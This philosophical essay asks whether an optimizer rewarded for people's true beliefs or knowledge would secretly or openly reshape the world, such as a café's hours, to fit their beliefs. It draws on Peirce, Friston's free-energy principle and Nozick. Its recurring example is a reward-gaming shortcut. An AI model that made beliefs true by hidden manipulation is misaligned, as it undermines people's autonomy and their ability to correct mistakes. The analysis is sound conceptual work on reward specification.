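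Being wrong is one of the main ways people come to doubt their beliefs. According to Peirce, the chemist Lavoisier would dream that some long process would have a certain effect, try it, and fail. He would then dream up a modification and try again, until he published his last dream as a fact. If a helper had made the first experiment succeed, Lavoisier would have published his first idea without revising it.

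Ana's belief about coffee grounds is *frozen*, meaning it stays as it is because nothing contradicts it. A frozen belief needn't be stubborn. Ana would give hers up if she saw slugs crawling over the grounds, but her friend makes sure she never sees any there. The customer who trusts his old leaflet over any sign is stubborn, because he keeps his belief despite the evidence against it.

Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, argues that inquiry essentially involves an open question rather than doubt. A detective inquiring into a robbery is curious about who did it. An actor who copies everything she does, without caring who did it, isn't inquiring. In another example, an old enemy of the fictional detective Inspector Morse kills a doctor, then plants false memories of the murder in Morse's mind and matching evidence in his flat, so Morse is convinced that he killed the doctor himself.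 Morse questions witnesses and searches the scene as usual to avoid suspicion, but Friedman says he isn't inquiring into who killed the doctor, because Morse thinks he already has the answer.

Friedman uses such cases to derive a norm that, roughly, a person shouldn't inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. This may be too strict, since people sensibly check doors they believe they have locked. But the case of Morse does show how a settled belief can go uncorrected even when the person who holds it isn't stubborn. Morse might change his mind at once if he saw a film of his enemy firing the gun, but he isn't looking for one.

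It is hard to find anything that Ana has done wrong. Friedman, in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), argues that norms of inquiry, which she calls "zetetic", conflict with more familiar norms about belief. For instance, someone counting the windows of a tall building should ignore the people in the street, even though she has good evidence for many beliefs about them. But neither sort of norm gives us grounds for criticizing Ana, because her beliefs fit her evidence and she has no open question to neglect.

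### What a person loses by always being right

Peirce's view of inquiry makes it hard to say that Ana has lost anything. He claimed that the only aim of inquiry is to settle opinion, because a firm belief satisfies people completely, whether it is true or false. By that standard, her friend has given her everything that inquiry could have given her, without her having to inquire.

Peirce thought some methods of settling opinion were better than others. Under the method of *tenacity*, a person clings to what he already thinks and avoids anything that might disturb it. A friend begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Tenacity fails because people keep meeting others who disagree with them. Under the method of *authority*, the state teaches approved opinions and punishes dissent. But no state can control every opinion, and some citizens will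 notice that people in other countries and centuries have believed quite different things. The *a priori* method is to believe whatever seems agreeable to reason, which Peirce thought made inquiry a matter of fashion. He preferred the method of *science*, in which beliefs depend on "something upon which our thinking has no effect".

Peirce's final argument for science was that people want their opinions to agree with the facts, and that there is no reason why the other three methods should bring this about. Changing the world to fit people's opinions does bring it about. Peirce admits that tenacity has its inconveniences, for example for a man who is determined to believe that fire won't burn him. An optimizer that could cool the flames would remove that inconvenience by making his belief true.

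Peirce also says that science is the only one of his four methods that a person can follow wrongly, and this point is more damaging to world-shaping. Someone who settles his opinions by tenacity can't misapply the method, because it requires whatever he thinks it requires. World-shaping has the same defect. If everything Ana concludes about her garden comes true, she will do as well by guessing as by reasoning carefully, and she can't learn to tell the two apart.

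When an optimizer makes the majority's beliefs true, people may even learn to reason badly. When it moved the café's opening to eight, the regulars who had read the sign became wrong, and the people who hadn't checked became right. After a few years of this, someone who noticed which habits led to true beliefs would stop reading signs and start asking what everyone else thought.

Ana also doesn't understand why her lettuces survive. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), feared that even a true opinion becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody ever challenges it. He thought that people who hold such an opinion forget the reasons for it, can't answer objections, and may end up hardly knowing what it means. It no longer touches their imagination or feelings. His remedy was argument, which he wanted teachers to supply artificially when everyone agreed. Ana has Ben to argue with, but he can't change her mind,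 because slugs never test her belief and she can always show him the lettuces.

How much is lost depends on the subject. There isn't much to understand about a café's opening hours, so someone who is merely right about them has most of what she needs. But a gardener who understands why her lettuces survive can work out what to do with cabbages, or in a wet year. Ana can only repeat what she did before. If she recommends coffee grounds to her sister in another town, her sister may lose every plant.

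Ana also depends on her friend without knowing it. If he moves away, she will have to deal with the slugs herself, with a credence of 0.997 that coffee grounds work and no other plan. Everyone depends on other people to make many of their beliefs true, as train passengers depend on the railway. But a passenger knows whom she is relying on, can complain, and can take the bus during a strike. Ana's friend could stop, or make only some of her beliefs true, without her knowing that he had made a choice.

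This matters even if the friend stays, because people will always need to find and correct some of their own mistakes. Nobody can make false beliefs about arithmetic true, or most false beliefs about the past, and someone whose other beliefs have always come true will have had very little practice at correcting mistakes. A contented person might still disagree, and Peirce himself could see nothing to say against a man who managed to spend his whole life avoiding whatever might change his opinions.

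### The dark room

Active inference, the theory that organisms reduce the errors in their predictions by acting as well as by perceiving, suggests that people might not mind. It is part of a wider framework, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, which says that living things keep their "surprise" low. Surprise here is a measure of improbability. If an organism's model of the world gives a sensation *s* the probability *p*(*s* | *m*), the surprise of that sensation is

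−log₂ *p*(*s* | *m*).

A sensation with a probability of one-half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits. Free energy is never lower than surprise and is easier for an organism to estimate, so an organism that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

If organisms are only trying to avoid surprise, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would ever surprise them. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in the form of a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston answers that surprise depends on the organism's model of the world as well as on the room. A person expects light, meals and company, so she would find a dark, silent room very surprising. Some animals have evolved to live in caves, and they would find a dark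 room unsurprising, as the theory predicts.

Christopher Thornton, an information theorist, complains that this makes the principle fit almost any behaviour. He imagines robots that film football matches, each with its own way of assigning probabilities. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot does nothing, because it expects pictures to consist of blobs. Another realizes there is a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Both have kept their surprise low. Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that people have no reason to stay in dark rooms, but doubts that every important feature of the human mind follows from the principle.

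Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) presses Thornton's complaint. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, then they presumably dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and the theory could explain anything they did. Their later reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, adds an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the room, so that the occupant's body stays in exactly the state it expects. They doubt that anyone would stay there either.

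An optimizer could improve the room further by supplying the friends, walks and weather that the occupant expects, so that her world fits her opinions. Friston's answer to why she would leave a dark room doesn't explain why she would leave this one, because this room matches her expectations.

One response is that people expect good things and act to bring them about. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), argue that these optimistic predictions drive people out of dark rooms. They describe a prediction's direction of fit as "a constant negotiation" that depends on how confident a person is that she can make the prediction come true. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz may treat this as a goal until she finds she isn't very good at maths, and then she revises it as she would a belief.

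Sun and Firestone object that a prediction counts as optimistic only because the person wants it to come true, so this answer relies on the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem. A man who predicts that he will drink too much tonight may bring less cash and ask his friends to keep an eye on him. If he only wanted his prediction to come true, he would order more drinks. The optimizer that makes fears come true as readily as hopes would help him drink too much.

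Staying out of dark rooms is also different from wanting to explore, as *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) also tries to explain curiosity. An agent that wants to avoid surprises in the long run has to learn about the world now, even if learning brings a few surprises. In the paper's mathematics, such an agent favours actions with a high *expected information gain*, meaning actions it expects to change its beliefs a lot.

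This is a better reason to leave the furnished room, because someone who has never been outside it will be badly surprised if she ever has to leave. But it motivates her only while she expects to learn something. When Ana's credence in coffee grounds was 0.6, she could expect to gain 0.29 bits of information from one test bed. At 0.997 she can expect only 0.004 bits, about a seventieth as much. By making her tests succeed, her friend has also removed her reason to run another. If he could guarantee that nothing would ever surprise her, she would have no long-term surprises to prepare for, even if she were an agent like the one Seth and colleagues describe.

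### Money, law and custom

Fitting the world to people's beliefs does not always do great harm to inquiry. People inquire perfectly well into prices, leases and the meanings of words, all of which depend on such fitting. A banknote buys bread because the baker expects his supplier to accept it, and the supplier expects the same of somebody else. If everyone stopped believing this, the note would be worth no more than its paper. A tenant believes she can stay in her flat until the lease runs out, and the courts make this true by stopping landlords who try to throw her out early. Similarly, words mean what people generally take them to mean.

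People can investigate facts that depend on shared belief because each person can be wrong about them. If Ana mistakes a ten-pound note for a twenty, the baker will correct her, and nobody will replace the note to make her belief true. The note's value depends on what people in general believe but hardly at all on what Ana believes, so she can investigate it much as she would a fact that doesn't depend on belief. A foreigner can likewise be wrong about what "biscuit" means in London, although Londoners as a group can't be wrong about it for long.

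Peirce's demand for something that our thinking doesn't affect would, taken literally, rule out money. But he also says that it must affect everyone, or be able to, so that all who investigate it will reach the same conclusion. Money meets this second condition. If Ana and Ben disagree about what a banknote will buy, they can go to the baker together and find out. The same evidence is available to both, and it doesn't change depending on who is looking.

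A world arranged around each person's opinions can't give them this. Ana and Ben can both be right about their lettuces only because they have separate gardens. If they swapped gardens for a summer, the friend would have to choose which of them to disappoint in each bed, or make each bed grow as its new gardener expected. In the second case, they would soon notice that lettuces did well for Ana and badly for Ben wherever they planted them. To prevent this, the friend would have to keep them apart, and an optimizer that did the same for a whole city would have to keep everyone apart.

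Most institutions also survive people finding out how they work. Drivers in Britain know that they keep left because everyone else does, and they still keep left. Deposit insurance works better when people know about it. But if Ana learned about her friend's visits, her credence in coffee grounds should go back to 0.6.

Some institutions change facts to fit mistaken beliefs. In England, a path can become a public right of way because people have walked along it for twenty years as if it already were one. The walkers may have been wrong at first, but the law eventually makes them right. One walker's belief isn't enough to do this. But anyone can look up the rule, and the walkers have to use the path openly, so the landowner has a chance to notice them. If he objects, he can prevent the rule from applying by making clear that he doesn't intend the path to be public. Once the path is public,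 it is public for everyone, including people who were sure it was private.

A stable institution differs from a world arranged around each person's opinions in three ways: individuals can still be wrong about it, the facts are the same for everybody, and people can learn how the institution produces those facts without destroying it. These are differences of degree, and some institutions do badly on the third. Merton's trade unionists were open about their rule against Black workers, but they could have watched the picket lines for another twenty years without discovering that the rule helped to cause the strikebreaking.

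## Whether rewarding knowledge instead of true belief removes the shortcut

An optimizer that counts true beliefs has no reason to prefer a world in which people can be wrong, share the same facts and find out how those facts come about. Its designer might therefore make it count knowledge instead. On the night before the café first opened at eight, Ana had a true belief about its hours but didn't know them. An optimizer that counted only knowledge would have earned a point that night for telling her the hours, but none for changing them.

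### Knowledge as part of a good life

A designer might also reward knowledge because she thinks it is good for people. Philosophers use "well-being" for whatever is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) divides theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, and desire theorists count whether people get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want them.

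Parfit (1984) suggests in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* that the good things might include rational activity, being a good parent, the awareness of true beauty, and knowledge, and that the bad things might include being deceived or manipulated. The legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods, including life, play, friendship, and knowledge sought for its own sake. Finnis (2014) argues in *Natural Law* that investigating facts gives a person reasons to be honest and self-disciplined, and that deliberating gives her similar reasons to pursue "other intrinsic goods".

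In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker tests whether something is part of well-being by comparing two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it. He thinks a life with more important knowledge is better for the person living it, and that extra pleasure, friendship, achievement or autonomy can't explain why. But the life with less knowledge presumably also contains fewer true beliefs, and that might explain the difference. A stricter test would compare a life full of knowledge with one containing the same true beliefs, all made true by a hidden helper. It is less obvious which of those lives is better.

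A person who wants to give her children knowledge can manage with the everyday meaning of the word. An optimizer compares many possible actions and chooses the one that scores highest, so it needs a test for which beliefs count. If the designer lists "knowledge" but tests only for true belief, because truth is easier to check, the optimizer will go back to making beliefs true by changing things like the café's hours. Subtracting points for Parfit's bad things, which include being deceived and being manipulated, might not stop it, because Ana's friend told her nothing false and manipulated the café's hours rather than Ana.

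### What knowledge adds to a true belief

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a true belief about which road leads to Larissa gets a traveller there just as well as knowledge does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* explains Plato's answer that knowledge is tied down, like the mythical statues of Daedalus. A traveller with only a true belief may lose confidence and turn back if the road seems at first to go the wrong way.

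Plato's answer explains why knowledge is usually more useful than true belief, but an optimizer that keeps adjusting the world can make a true belief just as useful. Suppose the road doesn't go to Larissa, and overnight the optimizer builds one that does, in the direction the traveller expects. He reaches Larissa without ever having reason to doubt his belief.

Linda Zagzebski doubts that a reliable source adds any value to a true belief. A good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a machine that nearly always makes good coffee. Similarly, people value reliable sources because those sources tend to produce true beliefs, so once someone has a true belief, the reliability of its source seems to add nothing. Philosophers call this the *swamping problem*, because the value of being right swamps the value of having been likely to be right.

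One reply is that people often value things for their history. They would value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana more than an exact copy, and value it for its own sake. Some philosophers think beliefs are like this, and that the believer's ability is what matters in a belief's history. In *A sensitive virtue epistemology*, Collin and Bolos (2018) set out the argument that knowledge is valuable for its own sake because it is a kind of achievement, and achievements are valuable for their own sake. An achievement, in this sense, is a success that comes from ability, like an archer's skilful hit.

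Some achievements are trivial or wicked, and these don't seem valuable. Defenders answer that an achievement can have some value as such while having little or negative value overall. Testimony is a harder problem. Jenny, who asked a stranger for directions, knows the way mainly because of his knowledge of the city. If knowledge is valuable because it is an achievement, telling Ana the café's hours may be hardly better than changing the hours to match her belief. An optimizer rewarded for her achievements would give her a hint and let her find the sign. Hints would be a good way to teach her geometry, but they would be irritating when she just wants to know when the café opens.

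In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) treats knowledge and achievement as separate goods that both involve a match between a mind and the world. In knowledge the mind has to match the world, and in achievement the world comes to match a goal. On this account, Ana gets neither good from the change in the café's hours, because her mind didn't adjust to the world, and the world came to match her belief, not a goal. Her friend gets both, since he set out to change the hours, succeeded, and knows what they are.

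### A real world built to suit

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) gives the best-known argument that people care about more than how their lives feel. He imagines a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person chooses. Someone floating in its tank could believe they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, be a certain sort of person, and not be limited to "a man-made reality".

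In 1989, Nozick returned to the experience machine and wrote that people value an actual connection with reality, "not simply having within ourselves true beliefs". The philosopher Roger Crisp, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), summarises Nozick's view of the good life as "you have to be in contact with reality". According to Kraut (2024), people inside the machine would be merely passive consumers of experience.

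World-shaping doesn't do this to anyone. Ana walks to a real café and drinks real coffee among other people. She is right about the hours, whereas most of what someone in the tank believes about their own situation is false. The trouble can't be that the reality is man-made either, because people made the café and set its opening hours to begin with. So the machine shows at most that contact with reality matters, and Ana has that contact. Her case is unusual because someone has fitted the reality to her opinion.

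Another of Nozick's examples shows why this might matter. An artist is proud of his work, but the critics only pretend to admire it. Nozick says the artist wants their admiration to be real, not merely to take pleasure in it. An optimizer could grant this wish by making the critics sincerely admire his paintings. But if they admire the paintings only because he believes they do, their admiration is not a response to the paintings, and his belief that he had painted something that moved them is still false.

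This objection works for admiration, love and trust, which people want others to feel for particular reasons. It is much weaker for opening hours, because hardly anyone cares why a café opens at eight.

Nozick also mentions a *result machine*, which produces in the world any result that a person would have produced. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*, a page for students, gives the example of someone who uses it to produce a cure for the common cold and then uses the experience machine to feel as if they had discovered the cure. The cure is real, but the person didn't discover it. Nozick objects that such machines live people's lives for them. World-shaping may do this to a scientist whose hypothesis somebody makes true, but hardly to Ana, who never set out to discover anything about the café.

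### Definitions the optimizer could use

If the optimizer is rewarded for *true belief*, it may shape the world in any way that makes the belief true. The definition excludes only fakes, such as repainting the sign while the door stays locked.

Suppose the optimizer scores points only for *safe belief*, which is belief that could not easily have been false. It can no longer rely on a forgetful friend or an owner who might change his mind, but it can tie the owner to a contract. Ana trusts old leaflets, so if she could easily have picked up one from another café that has changed its hours, her belief isn't safe. The optimizer can fix this by making every café in the city keep the hours printed in its old leaflets. Rewarding safe belief therefore rules out careless ways of changing the world but encourages thorough ones, which leave the owners less freedom.

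Safety may also be stricter than the ordinary meaning of "know". Barney could easily have been looking at a façade instead of a barn, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that over 80% of participants in one study said someone in his position knows it's a barn. In another study, most professional philosophers said the same.

Requiring a belief to be *true through the believer's ability* excludes much more. Collin and Bolos argue that a person deserves the main credit for being right only if she can tell whether the claim is true. In their example, a contestant in a music quiz answers "Rachmaninoff" whenever he hears choral music with several interweaving voices. The quizmaster is choosing between Rachmaninoff, Tallis and Palestrina, and happens to play Rachmaninoff. The contestant wins the point but can't tell the three composers apart. If a friendly quizmaster played only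 Rachmaninoff, the contestant would win every time but still couldn't tell them apart. By this standard, the optimizer gets no reward for secretly changing the café's hours.

The standard is too strict for some purposes, though. Someone who reads a timetable tonight couldn't tell from it whether her train was going to break down in the morning. If that means she doesn't know when it will leave, the optimizer gets no reward for publishing timetables. But a looser standard could reward the shortcut. Collin and Bolos report that John Greco thinks abilities depend on a person's surroundings. If so, René's coin-flipping might count as a real ability to forecast the weather in a city where the optimizer makes his forecasts come true.

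The designer could therefore borrow Goldman's restriction and count only beliefs formed in an *unmanipulated environment*, where nobody purposely arranges the facts to match them. This excludes all beliefs made true by deliberately changing the world, but it also excludes beliefs based on ordinary signs and promises.

It is also unclear how large an area counts as the environment. Collin and Bolos quote a puzzle from the philosopher Robert Brandom about Barney's county. Suppose that the rest of the state has real barns, the rest of the country has mostly façades, and the rest of the world has mostly real barns. Barney's eyesight is then an unreliable way to identify barns across the county, reliable across the state, unreliable across the country and reliable across the world. Similarly, if the optimizer has changed the hours of one café, Ana's street is a manipulated environment, but the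 city as a whole may not be.

A simpler rule would give the optimizer no points for a belief if it changed the fact in order to match that belief. This rule restricts the optimizer's conduct rather than defining knowledge, and it has a gap too. Suppose the optimizer truthfully tells the owner that 1,000 people expect him to open at eight, and he then decides to. Informing him has also made those 1,000 people's beliefs true. To decide whether this was world-shaping, someone would have to find out why the optimizer told him.

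Finally, the designer could *weight knowledge by how much it explains*. Otherwise, an optimizer could score well by teaching everyone trivial facts, such as the cricket averages of obscure players. Hurka reports that many writers value knowledge most when it covers many times, places and objects and explains many other things, as a physical law does. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) similarly lists "meaningful knowledge" among the basic goods. *The value of knowledge* (Greco 2021) describes Pritchard's stronger view that only understanding, not knowledge, is a genuine intellectual achievement.

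Weighting works well for the sciences because the optimizer can't change the laws of physics to match people's beliefs, so it has to teach them physics. Secretly changing the café's hours also wouldn't make Ana right about why it opens early.

Weighting works less well for beliefs about people. If most of a city's inhabitants believe that nobody there works hard unless someone is watching, the optimizer could make this true by rewarding people for being idle when unwatched. The belief is general and would explain a lot, so it would score far higher than a belief about an opening time. Hooker adds that knowing important facts about oneself, including one's own failings, is worth more to a person than knowing general truths about physics. An optimizer could then have strong reason to make a man a coward if he wrongly thinks he is one. Requiring ability as well as explanation would exclude these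 cases, as long as the optimizer worked in secret.

| What earns points | Secret world-shaping | Announced world-shaping |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safe belief | Allowed if dependable | Allowed if dependable |
| Belief true through ability | Mostly excluded | Allowed, unless the believer must be able to detect a failure |
| Belief formed in an unmanipulated environment | Excluded if deliberate | Excluded |
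| Knowledge weighted by explanation | Depends on the test for knowledge; small facts earn little | Allowed if the test for knowledge allows it |

### An optimizer that tells everyone

Someone who learns about a hidden helper and relies on him can know what he will bring about. An optimizer rewarded for people's knowledge could therefore tell them what it is doing. Suppose it finds that 1,000 people share mistaken beliefs about the opening hours of 200 cafés and shops. It announces that it will make these beliefs true, and it does. Anyone who trusts the announcement and knows that the others agree with her can now know when these places open.

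Openly changing opening hours to match people's beliefs can take less effort than telling people the real hours, even if they trust the optimizer, because it has to announce the arrangement only once. Suppose correcting one person about one place takes 1 unit of effort. Correcting 1,000 people about 200 places then takes 200,000 units. Changing the 200 opening times at 50 units each takes 10,000, and telling everyone about the arrangement takes another 1,000. Rewarding knowledge instead of true belief therefore raises the effort the shortcut takes from 10,000 units to 11,000. A single list of the real hours might take even less effort, but only if people would read it and remember 200 corrections.

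These people have knowledge, they are in contact with reality, and nobody has deceived them. Yet their city is arranged around what they happened to think. Someone who objects to this may be thinking of the people who have to carry it out, such as the barista who has to get up an hour earlier because strangers misread a leaflet. That complaint is serious, but it isn't about knowledge, and the optimizer could meet it by acting only when everyone affected agrees and is paid for the trouble.

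The complaint might instead be that inquiry suffers when nothing ever contradicts people's opinions. An announcement partly solves this, because people can then take the optimizer into account when they interpret what they see. They also gain a general principle that explains 200 opening times at once, which would earn the optimizer extra points if it weighted knowledge by explanation. But they have less reason to investigate the hours, because they would only learn what everybody thinks.

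The complaint might instead concern autonomy. Hooker assumes that a person has autonomy to the extent that she has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her value judgements, and she has thought about those judgements at least once. Jill would lack autonomy if Jack severely restricted her options or controlled her values. The optimizer does neither to Ana when it changes a café's hours. But it would severely restrict the options of a man who feared an illness if it announced that it would make him ill and then did, even though he would know exactly what was happening to him. This objection, too, would be much weaker if people could refuse to have their beliefs made true.

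Those who see nothing left to object to can argue that when everyone affected agrees, nobody is harmed, and people remain free to investigate whatever they like, every good on the usual lists is present, including knowledge. Anyone who still objects has to name a missing good, and neither Parfit's list nor Hooker's includes "facts that nobody has fitted to an opinion". They can add that people fit the world to ideas whenever they build a house or run a train on time, and nobody values the house less for it.

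They can also explain why the shortcut seems to leave something out. Greco reports Pritchard's view that anyone who denies that knowledge has special value must explain why it appears to have it. *In Defence of Swamping* (Dutant, 2013) suggests that the appearance comes from confusing value with expected value. A person who hasn't yet tasted two cups of coffee should prefer the one from the better machine, but once she has tasted both and found them equally good, she has no reason to prefer either. In the same way, people rightly prefer beliefs from good sources because they usually can't check whether a belief is true. On this view, a belief that someone else made true lacks nothing, even if it isn't knowledge.

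This is a good argument, and it may be correct for opening hours. But unlike the builder and the railway in the comparison, the optimizer works from what people believe, which they may never have wanted. A builder works from what the owners want, and a railway can choose a better time for next year's timetable if 8.14 suits nobody. If Ana decides that nine would suit the whole street better, her opinion will make no difference to the café, because the optimizer acts only on when she thinks it opens.
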